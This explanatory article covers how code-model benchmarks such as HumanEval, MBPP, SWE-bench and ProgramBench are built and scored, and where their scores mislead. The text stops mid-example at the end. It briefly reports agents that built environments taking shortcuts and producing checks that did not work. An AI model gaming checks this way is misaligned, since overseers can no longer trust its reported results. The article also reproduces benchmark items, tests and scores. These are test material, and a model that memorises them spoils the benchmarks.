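# Evaluation suites for base and instruction-tuned code language models: how they are designed and where they mislead

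## Two kinds of code model and the parts of a benchmark

A code language model is a program that has learned to produce code from a very large body of text and source code. Programmers use such models to finish a line as they type, to write a function on request and, increasingly, to carry out whole changes in a software project. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a suite is a set of benchmarks reported together. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, but these scores measure something narrower than general coding ability. Code models come in different kinds and benchmarks present tasks in different forms, so what one can infer from a score depends on the kind of model, the form of the tasks and the intended use.

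### One request in three forms

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check, which compared each name with a pattern of permitted characters. As Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, the pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break. A name ending in a line break therefore passed the check.

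Suppose someone wants a model to write this check correctly. One way to ask is to start the function and leave it unfinished:

```python
import re

def is_valid_username(name):
    """True if name has only letters, digits and @ . + - _
    and no line break at the end."""
```

This suits a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text or code. It continues from where the prompt stops. It may produce a correct pattern, or the common one with the dollar sign, which repeats Django's bug. It may also run on into a second function, since nothing in the prompt marks where the job ends. Many base models can also do infilling, which means generating a missing piece of code from the code on both sides of it. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which special markers label the code before and after the gap and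 the model generates the middle.

The same request can also be written as a message: "Write a Python function that checks a username, and make sure it rejects a line break at the end." A base model would continue this text, plausibly with a further requirement or the next exercise on a worksheet. On the download page for its 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model, Alibaba's Qwen team advises against using base models for conversation and suggests further training or infilling instead.

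An instruction-tuned model has had further training, which Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes as training on examples of instructions and their desired outcomes. The software around the model wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate background instructions, request and response, and the model answers the request. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, which covers everything done to the model after the base model is complete. Post-training also includes practice in using tools, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training favours those that earn a reward.

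Chang and colleagues compared base code models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning improved performance on some tasks but reduced it on others. Tuning raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 51.8% to 57.5% on a benchmark where the model completes functions from a written description, but lowered its score from 73.3% to 54.9% on an infilling benchmark. They also read a sample of the 7-billion-parameter pair's failures on that infilling benchmark by hand. Superfluous code accounted for 10% of the base model's sampled failures and 48% of the tuned model's. On two other infilling benchmarks, the share hardly changed.

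The request can also arrive as Grosse's bug report, together with Django's whole repository, the folder of several thousand files and about 400,000 lines that makes up the project. Here the model needs an agent scaffold, a program that lets it act in steps. The model writes a command, for instance to search the files for the validator's name. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. The model and the scaffold together are an agent. In this case the agent has to change the end of the pattern on two lines of one file, and most of the work is finding those lines.

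The label on a released model does not always show whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base is named as a base model, but Qwen presents it as designed specifically for coding agents. On the page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a user points out that the description calls the model "pre-trained only" but also lists post-training among its training stages. Anyone who needs a clean base model has to find out what training a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) has had.

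### The parts of a benchmark

A code benchmark needs the same components whatever form the request takes. The task is one problem and its criteria for success. The prompt is the exact text given to the model. One task can yield many prompts, as with the username check, which appeared earlier as an unfinished function and as a message. The evaluation harness is the software that builds the prompt, collects the output, runs it and records the result. The grader determines whether an answer counts as correct, usually by running tests. The metric combines the grades into one number.

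The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are easy to confuse. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "harness" for both the software that runs an evaluation and the scaffold that turns a model into an agent. The scaffold is part of what the benchmark measures, while the evaluation harness is the software that runs the benchmark. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check the database for the reservation. Similarly, a grader for code should run the repaired program rather than trust the model's claim that the repair works.

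### A HumanEval problem

OpenAI's HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is a benchmark of 164 single-function Python problems. The team wrote the problems by hand because its models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for source code, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (a plain-language description just below it), a reference solution and unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check the results. The problems have 7.7 tests on average.

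The first problem in the dataset, which OpenAI also publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is to write a function named `has_close_elements`. The function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and must report whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The docstring gives two examples. In one, the list is 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, the threshold is 0.5, and the answer is false.

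To test a base model, the harness sends the signature and docstring as the prompt, and the model continues with the function body. The harness cuts the output off at the first sign that the function has ended, such as the start of a new function or class. It then joins the body to the prompt, adds the tests and runs everything in a sandbox, a sealed environment that protects the computer from the generated code. Because many different programs can do the same job, grading depends only on whether the code passes the tests. The model's code need not resemble the reference solution, which compares every number with every other in two nested loops.

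This problem's seven tests catch some mistakes and miss others. One test uses the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a threshold of 0.95. The right answer is true, because 5.9 and 5.0 are only 0.9 apart. A solution that compares each number only with its neighbour in the list misses that pair and fails. But a solution that checks for a distance "less than or equal to" the threshold, when the docstring specifies strictly less, passes all seven tests. This is a false pass, a wrong solution that the grader accepts. It happens because only one test has numbers exactly as far apart as its threshold, 1.0, and that test's list also contains a pair 0.9 apart, so the answer is true either way.

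The usual metric is pass@1, the probability that a single answer from the model passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the problems. The general form, pass@k, allows k answers and counts the problem as solved if at least one passes. Chen and colleagues printed three sample problems with the chance that one answer from their 12-billion-parameter model Codex would pass: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for reversing a simple scrambling of letters. A benchmark of just these three would give Codex a pass@1 of about 36%, which doesn't describe its performance on any of them. Anthropic explains a pass@1 of 50% as success on half the tasks at the first try, but a model with an even chance on every task would also have a pass@1 of 50%, and it would be rather different to work with.

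Codex scored 28.8% on all 164 problems. Chang and colleagues have since tuned a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that scores about 82%.

HumanEval is usually paired with MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which appeared a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers who knew basic Python write 974 small tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its own reverse, as 73 is, because twice 37 is 74. MBPP's prompt includes all three tests that the answer must pass, whereas HumanEval's has only the docstring, which often contains examples but not the full set of tests. Austin and colleagues also put several solved problems at the start of the prompt, from which a base model can pick up the expected form of an answer. Their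 best result without further training on MBPP, 59.6%, counts a problem as solved if any of 80 answers passes. It therefore isn't comparable to Codex's pass@1 score on HumanEval, which is about half as high.

### A SWE-bench problem

HumanEval and MBPP tasks require short, standalone functions, while SWE-bench tasks come from changes that programmers made to real projects. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests to check that each task worked, which left 2,294 tasks.

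One task comes from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user complained that a function for laying out several charts accepts `True` and `False` as settings for sharing an axis, but stops with an error on 1 and 0, which Python programmers often use in their place. The task consists of that complaint and the repository as it was just before the fix. The answer must be a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

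The tests come from the pull request that fixed the bug, and the model receives none of them. Jimenez and colleagues ran them before and after applying the human-written fix, called the gold patch. The one test that failed before and passed after is the fail-to-pass test, which checks whether a patch fixes the reported bug. The 39 tests that passed both times are the pass-to-pass, or regression, tests, which check whether a patch has broken anything that used to work. To grade an answer, the harness restores the old repository, installs it, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. All 40 must pass. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the harness cannot apply even after automatically trying to repair its format. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

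Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, solved this task. Its patch added 1 and 0 to the values the function accepts. The gold patch treated every non-text setting as true or false and deleted an old warning about whole numbers at that point in the code. Claude 2's patch left the warning in place, although a setting of 1 no longer triggers it. Both patches pass all 40 tests, and each counts as one solved task.

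The regression tests affect the score. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by test result, all from runs where the prompt contained the files that needed editing. Under the full rule, 110 patches resolved their issue. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else. That kind of failure can't occur in HumanEval, because there is no code around the function to break.

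Scores have since risen a lot. In February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked, was 80.9% (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score that month because it had found flawed tests and signs that models had been trained on the solutions.

### What a score belongs to

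The first SWE-bench experiments used no agent. The full repository was far too long for any model's prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to include. Claude 2's score on the same tasks and tests varied with that choice and with the output format. It resolved 1.96% of the issues when a standard keyword search picked the files, and 4.8% when the prompt contained exactly the files that the gold patch edits. With those same files, it resolved 2.2% when instructed to write out each changed file in full instead of a patch.

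Changing the tasks can have as large an effect. Austin and colleagues edited 100 MBPP problems to remove ambiguities, standardize the function signatures and ensure that the tests matched the description. The same model scored 63% on the original versions and 79% on the edited ones.

A score therefore describes the whole combination of model, prompt, any scaffold, task set, grader and metric. Anthropic makes this point about agents, where an evaluation always measures the model and its scaffold together. It also applies to a model that answers once, and it matters most when comparing different kinds of model, because a prompt that suits one kind can be useless to another. Jimenez and colleagues found that the off-the-shelf versions of CodeLlama, an openly available code model, could not follow their instructions and typically returned placeholders or unrelated code. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter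 version on issues paired with the changes that resolved them. It resolved 3.97% of the tasks when the prompt contained the right files, not far behind Claude 2. A score of zero for the original CodeLlama would have been accurate for that set-up but would have poorly predicted what the model could do after a little more training.

Chang and colleagues tuned a base model in stages and tested each stage on HumanEval through a chat template. The model scored 81.7% after 5% of the first set of training examples, and 81.7% again after all the training. This would fit a model that could already write these functions and needed a few thousand examples to learn how to respond to a request. We cannot confirm this without a score for the base model, which they did not test with the chat template because it had never learned to use one.

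## Choosing tasks that represent software development

Anyone building a suite must first decide which activity the score should represent. An autocomplete tool and an agent that closes bug reports both produce code, but users rely on them for different things, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. This decision is easy to skip because ready-made benchmarks exist for most activities and the most popular one becomes the default. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) calls the result a "meaning gap", in which developers measure one task and then describe the score as general coding ability.

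### From a single function to a whole program

The smallest task in common use is writing a single function, as in the HumanEval problem about numbers that lie close together. Most working code also uses libraries, so a programmer has to know things like how to tell Python's `csv` module that a file separates its values with semicolons. BigCodeBench tests this skill with 1,140 tasks that call functions from 139 libraries, according to a comparison in *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026).

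Code inside a project also depends on the project's other files. CrossCodeEval has about 10,000 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript and C# where the missing line or two depends on code elsewhere in the repository. If the line calls a method that another file defines, a model that has not seen that file can only guess the method's name. RepoBench has similar next-line tasks in Python and Java.

Editing tasks start from code that already exists. In one format that Shibaev and colleagues built from Django, the prompt contains the error report from the failed tests and a source file with one broken method. The model has to find the method and return a corrected version. CRUXEval has 800 Python functions, and the model must predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output, without writing any new code. For example, the model might see a function that sorts a list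 and drops the last item, and have to predict what it returns for [3, 1, 2].

Resolving an issue, as in SWE-bench, combines several of these skills and also requires finding the right place in a large codebase. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks include the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent can run the original any number of times but cannot read its code or use the internet, and it may write in any programming language. The tests come from another agent, which explored each original with access to the source code and recorded its behaviour. The median task has 770 tests, and a solution must pass all of them.

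Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, GPT-5.5 had solved one task, in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another (Lieret, 2026).

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benchmark is impossible because the agent has only a little documentation and a program it can only run, and never sees the tests. Yang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that an agent could discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original program. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. GPT-5.5's success also shows that at least one task is possible. Still, the possibility of discovering each behaviour is a weak guarantee when the agent has to think of several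 hundred commands that another agent chose with access to the source code. Vetto, a company that makes tasks, also audited the released tasks, and in *ProgramBench Vetted* it offers 50 of its own with extra checks against duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat.

Large tasks also cost more to run. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ProgramBench cost an average of $27 per task, or about $5,400 for one pass through the benchmark.

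### What a base model can attempt

A base model can write functions, call libraries and complete repository code unaided, because each task means continuing a text or filling a gap in it. It can also predict what code returns if the prompt ends partway through an assertion, such as `assert f([3, 1, 2]) ==`. For editing tasks, the prompt usually needs a few solved examples to show the form of the answer.

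Agent tasks are harder to adapt for base models. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gives the usual view that benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, suit base checkpoints poorly because those are usually too weak to act as agents. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested four base models on agent tasks anyway. It let them write plain shell commands in a marked block of text, so they didn't need a chat template or formal tool calls. Reflection's own Beam base model and MiMo-V2.5-Pro could use this format, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra couldn't, so they have no agent scores in Reflection's table. We can't tell from the missing scores how much either model knows about fixing software.

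Beam's base model resolved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the finished model resolved 81.6%. The base model had already been through "midtraining", a late stage of base training on selected material, which in this case included software engineering and terminal use. Its score is therefore less remarkable than it would be for a model trained only on ordinary text and code.

Reflection's in-house evaluations turn agent tasks into single-answer tasks. In the repository tasks, the model writes one edit, and the harness applies it as a patch and runs the tests. In the terminal tasks, the model writes one script, and hidden tests check the state of the machine after it runs. This format removes the exploring and retrying that agents do, but it lets developers compare base models that can't yet interact with a scaffold over multiple turns.

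### Where tasks come from

Tasks mined from repositories are the most realistic in one sense, since somebody needed the change. The main difficulty is rebuilding a working copy of old software for every task. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this at scale to make training tasks. An agent built each environment, along with a script to distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. Some agents took shortcuts and produced checks that did not work, so Qwen filtered these out and then trained a separate model for the job.

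Mined tasks have two other common defects. The programmers who wrote the tests were checking their own fix and had no reason to allow for other correct ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The selection can also be lopsided. Shibaev and colleagues point out that Django alone supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified.

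Writing new tasks avoids both problems if the writers are careful, but it takes skilled people a lot of time, so the benchmarks stay small. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of original engineering tasks, has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, so no single project can dominate it as Django dominates SWE-bench Verified. But with so few tasks, each is worth almost a full percentage point. *MemTrace* (2026) lists 35 of the DeepSWE tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and 5 each in JavaScript and Rust. DeepSWE 1.1 grades the agent's committed code in a clean environment, which should stop anything else left over from the agent's session from affecting the result.

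Models can generate tasks with far less effort. The Qwen team planted bugs in existing projects, had matching descriptions written, and kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass. This produced about 800,000 training tasks in more than nine languages. The same process could produce benchmark tasks, but the planted bugs may not resemble the ones people make. Shibaev and colleagues took most of the bugs for their repair tasks from wrong answers by Qwen3 models. For 61 methods that all of the models got right, they created bugs by shuffling pieces of the code.

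Many generated tests check almost nothing. Yang and colleagues ran their tests against an obviously wrong dummy program, and it passed 18.5% of those written without quality checks. An automatic check for weak tests cut this to 3.7%, and the team deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

Usage records offer a different kind of realism. Kumarappan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, began with over a billion code completions, including whether the developer accepted, rejected or edited each one. They drew a sample of 50,000 that was deliberately rich in suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily rewritten. Three researchers then labelled 3,000 of these by situation and type of failure. The team ended up with six categories, each of which made up at least 5% of the poorly accepted completions in at least four languages:

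- using a library
- working out the purpose of the surrounding code
- translating between code and plain language
- working from very little context
- continuing a pattern
- completing complex syntax

For privacy reasons, none of the developers' code went into the benchmark. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks to fit the categories. In one task, a class manages subscriptions, and the model has to write the method that resumes a paused subscription. A good answer checks that the waiting period is over and uses the class's existing helper, so that the change is recorded in the audit log. Automatic checks and human reviewers cut the 2,052 candidates to 1,800. The most common reason for rejection, at 32%, was code that was too simplified or "textbook-perfect".

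Using one model to write tasks for another could favour models from the same family. In a test for this bias, models did not do significantly better on tasks from their own family, and their ranking barely changed when a different model generated the tasks. The best of nine models scored 43.5%.

In DevBench, then, the categories come from real use and the code does not. The score is also not the success rate that a developer would see, because the sample favoured difficult cases and the final set has exactly 50 tasks for each category in each of six languages. The team presents it as a diagnostic benchmark for this reason. The method is also closed to most builders, since few organisations have a billion completions to study. (An unrelated benchmark from 2024 is also named DevBench.)

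### How far a gain on one task carries

The choice of tasks would matter less if progress on one kind of task carried over to the others. Shibaev and colleagues tested whether it does, using three task formats built from the same version of Django, which should have favoured transfer. In the generation format, the model writes a method from its description and the rest of its file. In the completion format, the model gets the file up to about halfway through the method and writes the remainder. The third format is the repair task described above.

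The researchers used 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing, and kept related classes on the same side of the split. To find the tests that applied to each method, they replaced its body with a line that returns nothing and noted which of Django's own tests failed. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on each format separately. The study calls the starting models "base models", but both were already instruction-tuned. The last column of the results table reports performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

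| Model | Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | no extra training | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| 32B | generation | 71.0 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| 32B | completion | 66.0 | 74.7 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| 32B | repair | 69.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 25.5 |
| 7B | no extra training | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| 7B | generation | 58.2 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
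| 7B | completion | 19.8 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| 7B | repair | 55.7 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 15.0 |

All six trained models improved on the format they were trained on, by between 5 and 23 points. On the other formats, 5 scores rose and 13 fell. The one hint of transfer is that training on repair raised the generation score at both model sizes. But those gains are small, about 18 methods for the larger model and 10 for the smaller, and each model had only one attempt per method.

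Some of the losses have little to do with programming skill. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on completion fell from 52.9% to 19.8% on generation, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the output format. It reports the same problem in seven public models that other teams had trained on SWE-bench-style work. These models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but on the three Django formats and LiveCodeBench, 10 of their scores rose and 18 fell. Among the Django answers that went from right to wrong, 47% failed because of formatting or parsing and the rest because of errors in the code itself.

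In the most striking case, the ranking of SWE-agent-LM-7B and the model it came from depended on how they were tested. When prompted directly, SWE-agent-LM-7B solved 5.9% of the generation tasks, while the original model solved 52.9%. Inside an agent scaffold with a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-7B solved 24.5% and the original model solved none.

This evidence comes from one repository and a light training recipe that the authors did not try to optimise, so it does not show that coding skills never transfer. The authors accept that much stronger models tend to win on most tasks. The study does show that a gain on one format, especially after training for it, is poor evidence of a gain on another. This matters most when choosing between models with similar scores. Qwen3-32B beats the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder by 23% to 7% on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 43.5% to 60.2%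 on Django completion.

### How developers assemble their suites

Developers who release both a base and an instruction-tuned model usually report results on a separate suite for each. The table compares the coding benchmarks in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) with those that Reflection chose for Beam two years later.

| Kind of task | Qwen2.5-Coder, base | Qwen2.5-Coder, instruct | Beam, base | Beam, post-trained |
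|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and short problems | HumanEval, MBPP, MultiPL-E | HumanEval, MBPP, MultiPL-E, McEval, LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench | SciCode |
| Libraries | BigCodeBench (completion form) | BigCodeBench (instruction form) | none | none |
| Infilling and repository completion | HumanEval-FIM, SAFIM, CrossCodeEval, CrossCodeLongEval, RepoEval | none | none | none |
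| Predicting what code does | CRUXEval | CRUXEval | none | none |
| Editing and database queries | none | both | none | none |
| Work in a repository | none | none | SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro | the same three, DeepSWE |
| Terminal work | none | none | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Questions about a codebase | none | none | none | SWE Atlas |

In 2024, Qwen tested its base models on tasks that resembled autocomplete and its instruct models on tasks that resembled user requests. Reflection's base suite is closer to a preview of its agent suite, which makes sense for a company deciding whether a checkpoint is worth turning into an agent. Short function tests are now used mainly for base models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026) still averages HumanEval and MBPP scores to check that extra training has not damaged a base model's coding.

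Reflection's public suite no longer includes any infilling tasks. A team that wants a model for autocomplete would have to add them back and run them on the exact checkpoint it plans to use. Chang and colleagues found that on one infilling benchmark, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder scored 64.3% as a base model and 11.0% after instruction tuning.

The Qwen team raised a similar concern about its agent suite for Qwen3-Coder-Next, finding that fixing GitHub issues does not fully capture how people use coding agents in editors and terminals, partly because different tools require the model to write commands in different formats. The team therefore built an in-house test of five formats. GPT-5.2 followed one format correctly 84% of the time and another 14% of the time, while GLM-4.7's rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

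Published comparisons also need careful reading. In Reflection's table of base models, many of the rivals' scores come from their developers' own reports, sometimes with a different number of solved examples in the prompt. The table for finished models gives GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 scores of 61.0 and 68.0 on both DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, which looks like a copying error. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the vendors' reported DeepSWE scores as 66.9 and 67.5, though possibly for a different version of the benchmark.

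Both suites rely heavily on Python. All three of Beam's short-problem benchmarks for the base model use it, and other languages appear in Reflection's public tables mostly in the SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE results. Qwen tested its base models on eight languages, and scores varied widely. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% in Python and 39.9% in Bash, a shell scripting language.

Design, code review and long-term maintenance are missing from both. ProgramBench comes closest to testing design, since the agent decides how to organise the whole program. But its tests only check behaviour, so a program crammed into one file scores the same as a well-organised one that behaves the same way. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median solution had three files, compared with 15 in the original.

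Shibaev and colleagues suggest sources for the missing tasks: merged pull requests with reviewers' comments for code review, version upgrades for maintenance, and projects' records of design decisions for planning. Two of them drew up this list in discussion, and they urge others not to use it as it stands. Grading the tasks would be harder than finding them, because a review comment or a design plan can't be checked with a unit test.

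## Testing a base model by completion, infilling and likelihood

After choosing the tasks, a builder has to turn each one into text a base model can continue. In a completion test, the model writes the rest of a program, and tests check whether the program works. In an infilling test, it writes a missing piece from the middle. In a likelihood test, the harness supplies a correct answer and records how much probability the model gives it. Completion and infilling are closer to what users do with a model, but likelihood scores are much steadier, which matters when the models are small or nearly equal.

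### Completion

The exact end of the prompt can change the result. Models process text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and a space usually belongs to the same token as the word after it. If the prompt for the username check ends with `return`, the natural next token is a space joined to a name. If the prompt ends with `return` and a space, which looks the same on a screen, that token no longer fits. The model then has to continue with the bare name, a split that was rare in its training data.

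HumanEval's prompts end with a line break after the docstring, so the model's output should begin with the four spaces that indent the function body. If the harness trims those spaces, a correct `return` line ends up outside the function, which is a syntax error.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such prompt-boundary problems among the known side effects of tokens. It also tests models on HumanEval prompts with harmless changes, such as different white space, a new function name or a reworded docstring. On the original prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads tokens solved 32.9% of the problems, and a similar model that reads raw bytes solved 26.2%. The researchers then gave each model five altered versions of each problem and counted only the worst result. On this measure the byte model did better, scoring 18.7% to the token model's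 14.9%. Changes to white space and indentation produced the largest gap.

Worked examples in the prompt can also show a base model where to stop. For MBPP, Austin and colleagues put BEGIN before each sample solution and DONE after it. A model that copies the pattern writes DONE after its own solution, and the harness can cut the output there. HumanEval usually needs no examples because the unfinished function already shows the format.

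Without such a signal, a base model may keep writing. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this in *No Second Run*, which covers early versions of a model they trained from scratch. Given only a heading for a new example, the model wrote nearly identical division problems without stopping. Given the word "deepseek", it wrote something resembling a secret access key, then repeated one configuration block until it reached the length limit. They traced both behaviors to repetitive or badly cleaned training data.

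Harnesses therefore use stop sequences, strings that end the output as soon as they appear. Chen and colleagues used five for HumanEval: a new line that starts with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a hash sign. Suppose that a model receives the username prompt and the finished program looks like this:

```python
import re

def is_valid_username(name):
    """True if name has only letters, digits and @ . + - _
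    and no line break at the end."""
    return re.fullmatch(r"[\w.@+-]+", name) is not None

assert is_valid_username("ann lee")
```

The function is correct. The model also added a check on the last line, which is wrong because "ann lee" contains a space. None of the five stop sequences appears, so the harness keeps the line. The bad check halts the program before the benchmark's own tests begin, and the harness records a failure even though the function is correct (a false fail).

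Adding `assert` to the list would fix this case, but every extra stop sequence can cut off good code. Python allows a comment at the left margin in the middle of a function, and the hash-sign rule would delete everything after it. The `def` rule removes any helper function the model defines below the main one. A safer method is to let the model write up to the length limit, parse the output, and keep the requested function along with any helpers it calls. Reading a sample of failed answers also helps, since a correct function followed by something odd is easy to spot.

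### One protocol for seven base models

Cai and colleagues compared their finished base model, 801-30B-A3B, with six others of similar size. For the three code benchmarks, they gave no worked examples, sampled four answers per problem with little randomness, capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, and averaged the results. They made an exception for Google's Gemma 4, whose scores depended heavily on the prompt. They attributed this to the model's limited ability to follow instructions, so they tried several prompts and protocols and reported its best score on each benchmark.

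| Base model | HumanEval | EvalPlus | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 78.8 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71.8 | 83.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.0 | 79.4 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 70.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B | 68.1 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 64.8 | 73.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (best of several protocols) | 63.1 | 53.2 | 18.2 |

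Gemma came last on all three benchmarks even with this advantage. Its 18.2% on MultiPL-E, which covers ten programming languages in this test, is less than a third of the next-lowest score. Gemma may be weak in those languages, or none of the prompts may have suited it, but the table doesn't show which. The exception also makes the models' scores harder to compare, because the best of several scores partly reflects luck, and the other six models might have scored higher with the same treatment.

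They probably would have gained something, judging by the team's own model. Cai and colleagues tracked its HumanEval score during training under several protocols, and the best-scoring protocol changed from one checkpoint to another. To monitor training, they took the highest score at each point because they wanted to know what the model could do rather than how well it fitted one format.

EvalPlus adds stricter tests to HumanEval and MBPP problems. Extra tests cannot raise the score of a given set of answers, yet in the first two columns of the table, five of the seven models score higher on EvalPlus. The difference must come mainly from the mix of problems or from the prompts, and it moves 801-30B-A3B from first place to fourth.

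Two ways of choosing prompts are defensible when comparing models. One is to use a single prompt for every model and publish it. The other is to try the same set of prompts on every model and pick each model's best using a separate set of problems, so that a prompt that did well by luck doesn't inflate the reported score. If a builder tunes the prompt for one model and leaves the rest on the default, the difference in scores partly reflects the tuning.

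### Infilling

An infilling prompt holds the code before the gap, called the prefix, and the code after it, called the suffix. To teach this skill, developers cut a piece out of an ordinary file and move it to the end, with markers to show what went where. A model that only ever predicts the next token then learns to write the middle last. Here is the username check with its pattern missing:

| Marker | What follows it |
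|---|---|
| Prefix marker | the code up to and including `return re.fullmatch(r"` |
| Suffix marker | `", name) is not None` |
| Middle marker | nothing: the model writes from here |

The model should write `[\w.@+-]+` and then an end marker. The harness puts the three pieces back in order and runs the tests.

The markers differ between model families, and some models expect the suffix before the prefix. With the wrong markers, the model receives a program with a gap and a few strange characters. A very low infilling score is therefore a reason to check the format before drawing conclusions about the model.

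Stopping is harder in infilling than in completion, because the output has to meet the suffix exactly. If the model finishes the whole line, the joined program contains `", name) is not None` twice and won't run. In tests by Chang and colleagues, such superfluous code became much more common after instruction tuning.

Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval-Infilling with *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). Each item removes part of one of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions for the model to fill in. The single-line version removes one line at a time, which gives 1,033 items. In a problem about finding numbers that are close together, one item removes the line that computes the distance between two numbers. The next line, `if distance < threshold:`, remains and shows that `distance` needs a value. The multi-line version removes runs of neighbouring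 lines and has 5,815 items. The random-span version has ten items per problem and cuts at arbitrary characters, so a gap can begin in the middle of a word. HumanEval's own tests grade all three versions.

The item counts somewhat overstate how much the benchmark tests. All 5,815 multi-line items come from the same 164 short functions, so a model that has learned one of those functions well will pass many items. Some gaps are also trivial, such as a final `return False`.

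SAFIM, short for syntax-aware fill-in-the-middle, chooses its gaps by structure. Gong, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024), with 17,720 items in Python, Java, C++ and C#. They took code from programming contests and GitHub, all from after April 2022 to reduce the chance that models had trained on it. A parser splits each program into its grammatical parts, and the benchmark removes one complete part:

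- a block that carries out a step of the algorithm
- the condition that controls a loop or a branch
- a call to a library function

The harness grades the blocks and conditions by running tests. It grades library calls by comparing their syntax with the original, because running the program is often impractical. It also uses the parser to cut the output after the first complete part of the right type, so a model that fills the gap correctly but keeps generating can still pass. This makes the comparison fairer to models that often fail to stop, but it hides the extra code that a user would see in an editor. The score without this clean-up is therefore more relevant for an autocomplete tool. Random spans are also relevant for such a tool, since people pause in the middle of words.

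### Likelihood

A likelihood test needs a prompt and one reference answer. The harness feeds both to the model and records the probability of each token of the answer, given everything before it. The usual summary is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the reference answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

Lower is better. Take a function that should add two numbers, with the reference answer `return a + b`. This is 12 bytes long, since each plain character takes one byte. Suppose the model splits it into four tokens, where the last three each include the space before them:

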